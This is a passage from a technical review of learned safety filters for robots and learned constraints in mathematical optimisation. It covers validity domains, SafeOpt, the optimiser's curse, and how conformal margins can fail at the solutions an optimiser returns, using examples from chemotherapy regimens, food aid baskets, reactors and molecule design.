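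The second weakness is that the filter's value estimates are poor for the actions it has to evaluate. Reinforcement learning estimates the values from the actions of the safety policy it is training, and that policy avoids danger, perhaps by never gripping the bag. The nominal policy, which does the task, will propose other actions, such as lifting the bag or dragging it along the table. To address this, Nakamura and colleagues take half of the training trajectories from a policy that attempts the task. In a test with a scripted unsafe lift, a filter trained without those trajectories moved the arm erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

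They then ran the filters with a trained policy, making 20 attempts from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled (%) | Did not lift the bag (%) | Lifted without spilling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching to fallback policy | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smallest correction, without slope penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smallest correction, with slope penalty | 0 | 20 | 80 |

All three filters prevented every spill, but with two of them the policy completed no more lifts than it did unfiltered. The filter with the slope penalty more than doubled the number of successful lifts, but the policy still failed to lift the bag in 60% of attempts from one starting position. Nakamura and colleagues say that this filter sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not encountered in training.

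The world model's predictions can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a region absent from the training data. When the model predicted the result of driving in, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A filter that learns from such predictions will treat driving into the region as safe.

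To detect these cases, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. They designed the measure to separate disagreement caused by a lack of data from randomness in the system itself. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the reachability calculation counts the step as a failure, so the fallback policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar situations.

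The filter's accuracy depends on where the threshold is set. Seo and colleagues set it using trajectories held out of training, and in a test with the simulated car the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter identified only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter identified 96% of unsafe states but only 85% of safe ones.

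They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. The training data contained 3,000 successful and failed trajectories, and they tested each filter on 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Filter active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
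| Plain latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Filter with disagreement measure | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Filter counting all uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The disagreement measure reduced failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but successes rose by only four percentage points because more attempts ran out of time. The last filter, which also counted the system's own randomness as a danger, had slightly fewer failures but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

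Seo and colleagues found that conservative training alone did not help on this task. Two methods with conservative losses had failure rates of 33% and 41%, no better than the plain latent filter's 30%. Tabbara and Sibai's conservative filter did much better than their plain one, but on different tasks and with a different loss, so the results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that lowering the values of unfamiliar actions is not always enough to keep a system safe.

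Seo and colleagues set the threshold using a method with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee limits how often the filter will flag ordinary steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it will miss dangerous ones. They also point out that the world model can be wrong in familiar situations, where its networks may agree with each other.

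## Learned models of valid solutions

A learned barrier function classifies a robot's next state as safe or unsafe. A similar model can classify a complete solution, such as a drug regimen or a production plan, as valid or invalid, and an optimiser can then search for the best solution that the model classifies as valid.

### From records to a constraint

Nobody has a formula for the toxicity of a chemotherapy combination, but clinical trials record which drugs each group of patients received and how many had severe side effects. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) presents OptiCL, a software package that turns such records into constraints. The paper's other main example is a basket of food aid for the World Food Programme, which has to be cheap, nutritious and palatable. Cost and nutrients are simple sums, but palatability depends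 on what local people like to eat. In chemical engineering, the equations for a process often exist but are too hard for a solver. Fang and Serra list studies that use neural networks to predict the output of a fermentation process, the purity of separated gases and the power consumption of a compressor plant.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect past solutions and their outcomes.
2. Fit several models and keep the one that best predicts outcomes it was not trained on.
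3. Write the trained model into the optimisation problem as a set of constraints.
4. Solve the problem with an ordinary solver.

The model can be a regressor or a classifier. A regressor predicts the amount of toxicity, and the optimisation problem caps the prediction. A classifier predicts the probability that a regimen is acceptable, and the problem requires this probability to be, for example, at least 0.5. With a regressor, the user can change the cap without retraining. A classifier is necessary if each solution in the records is labelled only as acceptable or unacceptable.

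### Writing a trained model as constraints

Most solvers cannot call a neural network while they search, so the network has to become equations and inequalities. This is easiest for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum g of its inputs and outputs g if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fang and Serra write the output h as follows, where z is a variable that must be 0 or 1:

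- g = h − k
- 0 ≤ h ≤ Hz
- 0 ≤ k ≤ K(1 − z)

H and K are constants large enough never to restrict a genuine value. If g = 3, z must be 1, because z = 0 would force h to zero and make g zero or negative. Then k = 0 and h = 3. If g = −2, z must be 0, so h = 0 and k = 2. Repeating these lines for every unit reproduces the network exactly, apart from rounding.

The last two lines are big-M constraints, like the one for opening a factory, so a unit that should be off can still produce a small output if H is large. Large constants also slow the search. Solvers begin by letting z take fractional values, and with H = 1,000, z = 0.001 is enough for an output of 1, so the value of z is a poor guide to whether the unit should be on.

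A network with N units has up to 2^N combinations of units switched on and off, so extra units can make the problem much slower to solve. Having few inputs rules out many of these combinations. For example, five units in one layer have 32 possible on/off combinations, but with two inputs at most 16 of them can occur. Fang and Serra recommend trying a linear regression before any network. They also say that users can often remove up to half of a large network's weights and retrain it without losing accuracy, which helps because solvers work faster when most coefficients are zero.

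A decision tree is simpler to convert. For example, a tree might predict 10% toxicity when the dose of drug A is at most 50 and the dose of drug B is at most 20, and more than 20% otherwise. If toxicity is capped at 20%, the learned constraint is A ≤ 50 and B ≤ 20. When several leaves are acceptable, each gets a 0-or-1 variable. Exactly one of these variables must equal 1, and the solution must satisfy the conditions that lead to its leaf. A random forest needs these constraints for every tree, plus one equation that averages the trees' predictions.

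### Modelling the requirement and modelling the data

A model of the requirement predicts whether a solution is acceptable. Its predictions tend to get worse far from the training data, and nothing in the four steps keeps the optimiser close to those data. Researchers therefore often add a second model, which describes where the data lie. The region it accepts is the validity domain. (Some papers call it a trust region, but it has nothing to do with the limit on policy changes in CPO.)

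Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, use wine to illustrate the problem. They trained a neural network to predict critics' scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. The resulting wine had both high acidity and a high pH, although pH falls as acidity rises. When they restricted the search to a validity domain, it returned a more realistic wine.

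A solution can be close to the data without being acceptable. An unpalatable food basket can lie in the middle of the data if the records include many such baskets, and a delicious one can lie outside the data because nobody has tried it. But if the records contain only acceptable solutions, the validity domain may also have to serve as the model of the requirement.

### Types of validity domain

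Suppose a reactor has run many times near 100°C and 1 bar and many times near 200°C and 5 bar, but never in between.

The bounding box keeps each variable within its observed range. It excludes 250°C, but it accepts 200°C at 1 bar because it limits each variable separately.

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the data points. To enforce it, the optimiser gives each data point a non-negative weight, the weights must add up to 1, and the solution must equal the weighted average. The hull excludes 200°C at 1 bar but accepts 150°C at 3 bar, halfway between the two groups. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, note that it also fills in any holes and inward curves in the data. Maragno and colleagues suggest dividing the data into clusters and requiring the solution to lie in one cluster's hull. In the food basket problem, solving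 50 clusters in parallel cut the running time by 89% and made the basket less than 0.25% more expensive on average.

An enlarged hull also accepts points within a distance ε of the original hull. When Maragno and colleagues tried this on a simplified food basket problem, the cost fell as ε rose. True palatability stayed near the required level until ε reached about 0.25, so the model remained accurate a short way outside the data.

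A one-class support vector machine (SVM) measures how close a new point is to a selection of the data points. Each selected point contributes a learned weight times exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the new point, and the SVM accepts the new point if the total reaches a threshold. With γ = 1, the exponential is 0.37 at a distance of 1 but only 0.02 at a distance of 2, so the SVM can exclude the gap between the reactor's two operating ranges. If γ is too small, the SVM accepts points in the gap, and if γ is too large, it accepts only small regions around individual data points.

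The SVM constraint is not convex, so finding the best solution requires a global solver. Schweidtmann and colleagues use it only if the data have holes or separate clusters, and otherwise use the hull. To check for these, they draw a ball around each data point, enlarge the balls and look for gaps that persist over a wide range of sizes. Their formulation of the SVM constraint also made the problem over 3,000 times faster to solve than common formulations did.

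An isolation forest consists of trees that split the data at random, for instance by whether the temperature is at most 170°C. Outliers usually take fewer splits to separate from the rest of the data. Shi and colleagues accept a solution only if every tree needs more than a set number of splits to isolate it. The solver can handle this condition in the same way as a decision tree.

In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) define the domain as the convex hull of the data points' inputs, observed outcomes and objective values together, rather than of the inputs alone. They normally include only feasible data points. A candidate and its predicted outcome must together lie in this hull, so the hull excludes predictions that do not fit the observations.

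In their example, the true objective is (x−1.75)², with measurements at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The learned model is a straight line that predicts lower values for smaller x. With the ordinary hull, the optimiser returns x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull rules this out because it allows only the measured outcome at x = 1. The optimiser then returns x = 1.375, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14.

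### Results for food baskets and chemotherapy

For the food basket, Maragno and colleagues used a simulator instead of a survey. It scored 121,589 baskets from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfectly palatable), and the optimiser had to find the cheapest nutritious basket with a predicted score of at least 0.5. They repeated this for 100 sets of costs and compared the predictions with the simulator's scores. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error).

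| Model | Error in validation | Returned baskets, no hull | Returned baskets, with hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Without the hull, most of the models were wrong by about half the scale for the baskets the optimiser returned. With the hull keeping solutions near the data, the neural network was as accurate for those baskets as it had been in validation, but the tree-based models still had larger errors than in validation. The hull also made the problem slower to solve, taking 60 seconds instead of half a second with boosted trees.

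The chemotherapy problem used 495 groups of patients from trials of treatments for advanced stomach cancer. Maragno and colleagues trained models on 320 groups from trials up to 2008 and then proposed regimens for 96 later groups. Separate models predicted survival and several kinds of severe side effect. Each regimen could contain up to three drugs, and the data marked each drug as present (1) or absent (0). An average of two different patterns of zeros and ones always contains a fraction, so the hull accepted only drug combinations that had appeared in a trial.

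The proposed regimens raised average predicted survival from 10.9 to 12.1 months, and the share of groups within the limit on overall toxicity rose from 85% to 94%. When the optimiser had to respect only the overall limit, predicted survival rose further, to 12.5 months, but the share of groups within the limit for blood toxicity fell to 71%, compared with 81% under the original treatments and 82% when every type of toxicity had its own limit. The extra survival therefore came partly from choosing regimens with more of the side effects that the overall limit did not control.

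These outcomes are predictions from a larger set of models trained on all the data, because the trials do not show what the proposed regimens would have done. They leave out groups for which the optimiser found no acceptable regimen. The published percentages all fit a total of 85 groups, which suggests that 11 were left out.

### Comparing the domains

Zhu and Burer compared four validity domains on seven known functions of two to ten variables. They varied the sample size, the noise, the sampling method and the type of model across 37,800 experiments. In each experiment the optimiser minimised a learned objective, and they measured the gap between the predicted and true values at the solution it returned. The table gives the median gap as a multiple of the median gap for the bounding box, for data spread evenly over the search space.

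| Function | Convex hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The extended hull had the smallest error on every function except Peaks, and on all seven when the data were concentrated around the true optimum. The ordinary hull often did little better than the box. The isolation forest was better than the ordinary hull on three functions and worse on four. It took about 40 seconds to set up, while the others took about a second or less.

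Shi and colleagues had earlier reported that the isolation forest was the best of the domains they tested, in both solution quality and running time. Zhu and Burer adopted Shi and colleagues' test procedure, so the two sets of tests were broadly similar, yet each group found its own method best. Zhu and Burer did not test the one-class SVM or an enlarged version of the ordinary hull.

In another test, the learned function was a constraint. The true requirement was to stay within a distance of 1 from the origin, and a neural network learned this distance from 1,000 noisy samples. The median violation under the ordinary hull was 90% of that under the box with five variables, and 19% with ten. Under the extended hull, it was zero in both cases. This is unsurprising, because the true region was convex and the extended hull used only samples that appeared to be feasible. But Zhu and Burer report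 similar trends when they also included the infeasible samples.

With five variables, the extended hull gave safer solutions than the box, but their objective values were twice as far from the true optimum. Enlarging the extended hull by a tenth of the search space's diameter cut this distance to 38% of the box's, but raised the median violation from zero to 24% of the box's.

Zhu and Burer also set avocado prices in eight American regions, using a demand model trained on past sales. Without a validity domain, the predicted weekly profit was $45.8 million, with prices at the $2 maximum in seven regions and far from the observed data. The predicted profit fell to $39.5 million with the box, $38.0 million with the ordinary hull, $34.4 million with the isolation forest and $32.5 million with the extended hull.

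They describe the last figure as 4.6% above average revenue of $31.1 million in a typical off-peak week. But that figure is profit after subtracting shipping costs of at least $3 million, so the model is predicting revenue at least 14% above the average. Nobody charged the proposed prices, so none of these predictions has been tested.

A validity domain cannot correct a learned model's errors in the region covered by the data. Ensembles and statistical margins can help with these errors, and *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses margins to provide formal guarantees of feasibility.

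### Hulls with many variables

With many variables, a convex hull may exclude almost every new solution. Zhu and Burer cite an argument by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, with 100 or more variables, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones.

Suppose 100 variables vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new point is typically about 10 from the centre. In the direction of that point, the furthest of a million data points typically reaches only about 5, so the new point lies outside the hull even though it comes from the same source as the data. It would take about 10²³ data points for one to reach 10 in that direction.

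An optimiser confined to the hull may therefore miss good solutions where the model is accurate. Maragno and colleagues give this as their reason for enlarging the hull. The problem is smaller when the variables are strongly correlated, because the data then vary in fewer independent directions.

A restrictive hull can still help when the model is poor outside it. In a test with 20 variables, Zhu and Burer found that the median prediction error with the ordinary hull was 9% of the error with the box, and with the extended hull it was 1%. They could not include the isolation forest because a single experiment with it could take over half an hour.

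### Learning the boundary during the search

The methods so far use data collected before the search begins. An optimiser that can run new experiments can improve the learned constraint in the areas it is searching. Bayesian optimisation does this when experiments are expensive. It usually fits a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty at every point, and uses both to choose the next experiment.

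According to *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition* (Onoue and Kojima, 2026), early methods for unknown constraints fit a separate Gaussian process to each constraint. These methods typically combine a candidate's estimated feasibility with its expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

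A common way to score a candidate is to multiply its expected improvement by its probability of feasibility. Suppose the constraint is g(x) ≤ 0, and for one candidate the model predicts g = −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate has an 84% chance of being feasible, so if its expected improvement is 5, its score is 4.2. A second candidate has a predicted g of 0.1 with the same standard deviation, which gives it only a 16% chance of being feasible. But its expected improvement is 30, so its score is 4.8, and the optimiser evaluates it first.

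Trying a candidate that will probably fail makes sense if a failure only wastes an experiment, but not if it could injure a patient or break a machine. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is for problems where a failure could do this kind of harm. It starts from at least one point known to be safe and tests only points it can show to be safe with high probability.

SafeOpt infers which untested points are safe by assuming a limit on how fast the constraint g can change. Suppose g cannot change by more than 2 per unit of distance, and a measurement at x = 0 shows that g is at most −0.8. Every point within 0.4 of zero must then be safe. If a measurement at x = 0.4 shows that g is at most −0.5 there, the safe region extends by another 0.25, to 0.65. SafeOpt picks the most uncertain of the points that might be optimal or might enlarge the safe region.

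SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, so it may never find a better safe region on the other side. Its safety guarantee also depends on its assumptions, including how fast g can change. If g could change by 4 per unit in this example, the first measurement would show that points are safe only up to x = 0.2, and an experiment at x = 0.4 could violate the constraint.

### Generating valid candidates

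A generative model produces new designs that resemble its training data. If all the training examples are valid, many of its outputs should be valid too, so an optimiser can search those outputs instead of the much larger space of all possible designs.

Drug designers use this approach with molecules written as text. In SMILES notation, CCO stands for ethanol, while C1CC is invalid because it opens a ring without closing it. A neural network called an autoencoder can learn to compress the text of known molecules into short lists of numbers and to turn such lists back into text. The optimiser then adjusts the numbers to improve a predicted property, such as how strongly the molecule binds to a target. The training molecules occupy only part of this numerical space, and elsewhere the network may produce invalid text, so the search may need a validity domain here too.

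Another solution is to change the notation. In SELFIES, which Mario Krenn and colleagues introduced in 2020, every string decodes to a molecule that satisfies basic limits on chemical bonds. This enforces one constraint by construction, but the molecule may still be toxic, unstable or impossible to make. Checking for those problems requires separate models or laboratory tests. A high pass rate among random samples may not hold for the molecules an optimiser selects.

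## How learned boundaries fail when an optimiser searches against them

A learned constraint can be accurate for nearly every solution in its data but still fail for the one an optimiser returns. This is partly because a solution on the boundary has no slack, so it is infeasible if the learned constraint is even slightly too lenient there. Picking the best of many candidates also favours those that look better than they are. The search can also move away from the data, into regions where the model's errors are much larger.

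### Errors at the edge

Suppose the true constraint in the running example is x ≤ 1, and a model fitted to past trials puts the limit at 1.02. Over the range from 0 to 2, the model misclassifies only the points between 1 and 1.02, or 1% of the range. But an optimiser minimising (x−2)² under this model returns 1.02, which is infeasible. A model that puts the limit at 0.98 is just as accurate, but with it the optimiser returns 0.98, which is feasible.

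When a learned constraint is active, its value at the returned solution is zero, so the true constraint value there equals the residual. If the residual is as likely to be positive as negative, the solution is infeasible half the time. A more accurate model makes the violation smaller but no less likely. With a limit of 1.002, the model misclassifies only 0.1% of the range, but the solution is still infeasible.

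This can happen even if the optimiser is not searching for errors. Most random solutions lie away from the boundary, so a model can score very well when tested on them and still be wrong about the solution the optimiser returns.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can come top because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and choosing the highest estimate favours both.

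In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. The original paper understated the disappointment because of an error in its simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes the error, and the table gives the corrected figures.

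| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options are equally good, overestimating one of them leads to disappointment but not to a bad choice, because no other option would have been better. An error of the same size in a constraint can be more serious. An engineer who overestimates a bridge's strength may choose a design that falls down over one that would have stood.

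### How large the winner's error can be

When a model scores N candidates and a search picks the one with the highest score, the error in the winning score tends to grow with N. The preprint *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) calculates by how much. It assumes that the model's errors average zero and have scale σ, which is the standard deviation if the errors are normally distributed.

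The winner's over-prediction cannot exceed the largest of the N errors in the pool, which averages at most 2σ√(ln N). For a lower bound, Ma and Zhao suppose that all the candidates are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error. Let t be the level that a single error exceeds with probability 1/N. The probability that at least one of the N errors exceeds t is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so the winner's average over-prediction is at least 0.63t.

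For 10,000 candidates, the upper bound is about 6.1σ and the lower bound is about 2.4σ. The table's middle column gives the actual average when the candidates are equally good and the errors are normal.

| Candidates | Lower bound | Average with normal errors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 2.5σ | 4.3σ |
| 10,000 | 2.4σ | 3.9σ | 6.1σ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0σ | 4.9σ | 7.4σ |

If a model's errors are normally distributed, going from a hundred candidates to a million only doubles the average error of the selected candidate, because very large errors are rare. A wide search is more dangerous if a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose a model badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A test on 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of including none of these. A pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 10,000 almost certainly does. If the error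 is large enough to rank overrated candidates above all the others, the search will select one whenever the pool contains any.

A model's average accuracy does not show whether it will mislead an optimiser. In a set of 100 candidates, say one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. A model that is off by 0.2 on every candidate still ranks the best one first, because it predicts at least 0.8 for that candidate and at most 0.2 for the others. A second model is exactly right about 99 candidates but predicts a value of 2 for a worthless one, so the optimiser chooses that one. Both models have a mean squared error of 0.04.

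### From learned objectives to learned constraints

All of these results are about learned objectives, where the search maximises the estimate that contains the error. A learned constraint only determines which candidates qualify, and a separate objective, which may be known exactly, ranks them.

The upper bounds still apply, because their proofs assume only that the winner comes from the pool. The winner's residual therefore cannot exceed the largest residual in the pool. An accepted candidate has a learned constraint value of zero or less, so its true value is at most its residual. With 10,000 candidates and errors of scale σ, the average violation is therefore at most about 6.1σ. Similarly, the chance that the winner has a rare fault cannot exceed the chance that at least one candidate in the pool has it.

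The lower bounds do not carry over so easily, because the objective may be unrelated to the model's errors. If the candidates with the best objective values are all well inside the true limit, wrongly accepting a few others elsewhere does not change the result. But constraints usually matter because the objective keeps improving up to the boundary and beyond it. The best candidates are then infeasible, and the optimiser can select them only if the model wrongly accepts them.

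Suppose 1,000 bridge designs are lighter than any safe design, and each exceeds the true load limit by three standard deviations of the model's error. The model has a 0.13% chance of accepting any one of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 74% chance that it accepts at least one, and the search then returns an unsafe design. With 100 such designs, the chance is 13%. The search selects for errors only indirectly, because it returns the lightest design the model accepts, and the model accepts an unsafe design only when it makes an error.

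A penalty method is closer to the original setting because it adds the predicted violation to the objective. Any error in that prediction becomes part of the score that the search optimises, so underestimating a candidate's violation directly improves its score.

### Measurements of the winner's error

Ma and Zhao tested their bounds on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two tasks had 1,152 and 576 candidate settings for a machine-learning program, and the third had 15,625 neural network designs. They drew pools of up to 1,000 candidates, used a model to pick the winner, and counted a failure if the model had overrated the winner by more than a set tolerance.

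More selection did little harm to some models. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to 33% of random candidates, but their failure rate on the winning candidate fell to zero as the pools grew. This is probably because both predict by averaging past results. They cannot predict a value above the best one in their data, so a candidate gets a very high prediction only if it resembles several good ones. The overrated candidates seem to have been mostly mediocre ones that never ranked near the top.

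Linear regression was much less predictable. On one task, two regressions fitted by the same procedure overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, one never failed and the other always did. On the neural network designs, linear regression failed in 95% of pools of 100 and in every pool of 1,000. No result exceeded the theoretical upper bound, but the bound could not be used to predict which of two similar models would fail.

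In another test, Ma and Zhao trained a linear model only on candidates from the worse half of the first task and accepted its recommendation without checking it. The model predicted a value of 0.43, but the true value was 0.34, a shortfall of 22% of the task's whole range. The training data contained no good candidates, so the model's predictions for them were extrapolated from bad ones.

### Search that leaves the data

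A model can be accurate across the range of its data and very wrong a short distance outside it. Suppose the true constraint is x² ≤ 1, and all past trials have x between 0 and 0.6. The best straight-line fit to x² over that range is 0.6x − 0.06, which stays within 0.06 of the curve there. The learned constraint, 0.6x − 0.06 ≤ 1, permits x up to about 1.77. An optimiser minimising (x−2)² therefore chooses x ≈ 1.77, where x² is about 3.1, over three times the limit.

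The error is large because the optimum under the learned constraint is far from the trials. Chance plays no part, since the model has no random error, the optimiser did not screen a large pool, and more trials between 0 and 0.6 would give the same line.

The food basket experiments of Maragno and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Confining the search to the convex hull of the data removed most of the boosted-tree model's extra error at the returned baskets, so most of that error came from searching outside the data. The rest is about what one would expect if the optimiser favoured baskets inside the hull that the model overrated.

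Offline optimisation is the task of improving a design using only a fixed set of past results. *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Sotirov, Paine and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical failure, in which the model wrongly predicts very good values in a thinly sampled area and the optimiser moves there. One response is to train the model to make pessimistic predictions. The paper does this by taking a step from each data point in the direction the model predicts will improve the objective, then limiting how far the average prediction at the new points can exceed the average at the old ones. On test functions with one to three variables, this helped a model built from a quantum circuit avoid the worst solutions. On a function with many local optima, it did so by keeping solutions closer to the data.

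Even in theory, a model that is accurate on average may not be enough to find a good solution. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs by Balkanski and Singer that some functions are easy to predict from samples, and easy to minimise once known, but impossible to minimise from samples. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a reasonable number of samples is enough to predict values accurately on average, yet no algorithm can use those samples to guarantee a solution whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on how the variables divide into groups, and the samples reveal enough about the groups to predict almost every value but not enough to locate the minimum.

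Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard algorithms, including a form of gradient descent on convex functions, a model is good enough if it is accurate along the optimiser's path, even if it is poor everywhere else. But the path depends on the model, so nobody knows where the model has to be accurate until after training it.

In some problems, the good designs are too far from the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of error, and describes conditions in which no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions. A validity domain would keep the search away from such predictions, but it would also exclude the best designs.

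### Molecules under continued optimisation

Drug design allows a direct test of what happens as a search continues, because software can check whether a molecule obeys the basic rules of chemistry. *DBMol* (2026) designs small molecules to bind to a chosen protein. It starts from a relaxed version of a molecule, in which features such as atom type can take in-between values. A model that predicts how molecules and proteins fit together guides a series of small changes to this version, and a second model, the denoiser, turns the result back into an ordinary molecule.

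The researchers varied only the number of guided steps and found that too many reduced the proportion of chemically valid molecules. They explain that stronger guidance can move the relaxed version further from anything that corresponds to a real molecule, leaving the denoiser more to correct.

Reducing the number of denoising steps produced a similar trade-off. The final molecules stayed closer to the optimised version and more of them met the design target, but fewer were valid. A chemist can at least identify and discard invalid molecules quickly. No quick check exists for a requirement such as low toxicity, so the same kind of decline could go unnoticed.

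A molecule can also be valid but useless. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) includes an experiment that optimises only a docking score, a program's estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. Greasy, carbon-rich molecules scored best. Such molecules tend to stick to many different proteins and dissolve poorly, so the researchers did not consider them meaningful results. They ran the experiment once, to illustrate a weakness of docking scores they already knew about. The problem had no constraint requiring the molecules to dissolve, so nothing stopped the search from favouring these ones.

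Optimisation does not always reduce validity. *Gotta be SAFE* (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a molecule generator to produce molecules with a target value of a simple property. After 50 training steps of 100 molecules each, the generated molecules clustered around the target, and all were valid and distinct.

Several features of that experiment kept the optimisation pressure low. Training was short, and a KL divergence penalty discouraged the generator from moving far from its starting point. The reward also peaked at the target, so overshooting gained nothing. A docking score has no such peak, and a search can keep improving it by making molecules greasier. The study did not vary these features separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

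### A margin that protects only random points

A common response to errors in a learned constraint is to add a margin. A conformal margin is large enough to cover the residual at a chosen share of random points, such as 90%, according to held-out data. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, a preprint, show that this coverage need not extend to the solution an optimiser returns. Their counterexample has two variables, u and v, each between 0 and 1:

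1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1.
2. The learned constraint ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. The residual is therefore equal to u.
3. The held-out points are uniformly distributed over the square, so the residual is at most 0.9 for 90% of them. With plenty of data, the 90% margin is 0.9, which tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1.
4. The solver minimises βu − v, where β varies from one problem to the next. Every such objective improves as v rises, so the solver always goes to v = 0.1.
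5. If β is positive, a small u is better, and the solver returns (0, 0.1). This satisfies the true constraint with room to spare.
6. If β is negative, a large u is better, and the solver returns (1, 0.1). There u + v = 1.1, which breaks the true constraint.

The proportion of infeasible solutions is therefore the proportion of problems in which β is negative. It can range from 0% to 100%, even though the margin covers 90% of random points in every case. Only 5% of randomly chosen points that the tightened constraint accepts would be infeasible.

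Increasing the coverage to 99% tightens the constraint to v ≤ 0.01. The solver then returns (1, 0.01) whenever β is negative, and this point is still infeasible. The violation has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01, but in the theorem a violation counts the same whatever its size. If the requirement had some tolerance, the larger margin would be an improvement.

The margin can worsen the objective without making the solution feasible. If β = −0.5, the best feasible point is (0, 1), where the objective is −1. With the 90% margin, the solver returns (1, 0.1), which is infeasible and has a worse objective value of −0.6.

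The failure occurs because the model leaves out a variable that affects both the true constraint and the objective. When the objective favours a high u, the solver moves to the points where the model is most lenient. The learned constraint in this example is also never too strict, but the failure does not depend on that. Thind and colleagues repeat the argument with the constraint v ≤ 0.5, which is correct on average. Its 90% margin is 0.4, so the tightened constraint is again v ≤ 0.1 and the solver returns the same points.

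### Violations at returned solutions

Thind and colleagues then measured the effect on three simulated engineering problems. A methane reactor must produce enough benzene, the Williams-Otto chemical plant must produce enough of its product, and Hanoi's water network must maintain enough pressure at every junction. A learned constraint replaced the simulator during each search, and the simulator then checked the returned solutions. The table gives averages over five repetitions with 200 objectives each.

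| Problem | Infeasible without a margin | Infeasible with a 90% margin | Random inputs covered by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% | 89–94% |
| Williams-Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% | 90–92% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% | 90–92% |

Symmetric errors at solutions on the boundary do not explain the violation rates near one half, because the researchers had fitted these models to overestimate the true constraint at most of their training points. If the returned solutions had been typical points, the models would have been too strict at most of them, and far fewer than half would have been infeasible.

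The same caution in the models helps to explain why adding the margin made so little difference. On the Williams-Otto plant, the margins ranged from −0.001 to 0.008, compared with a required product flow of 0.64, because the model alone was already cautious at about 90% of random inputs. In six of the 15 runs the margin led to slightly more violations, at most three extra in 200, and in two of those six it was negative and so loosened the constraint. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a large margin, but stronger evidence that a model can be cautious at about 90% of random inputs and still be too lenient at a third to a half of the returned solutions.

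The choice of objectives may also have raised the violation rates. The objectives appear to come in equal numbers from five families, two of which are designed to steer the solver towards points where the residual is large. Most users would not choose their objectives that way.

### Coverage at the points the solver chooses

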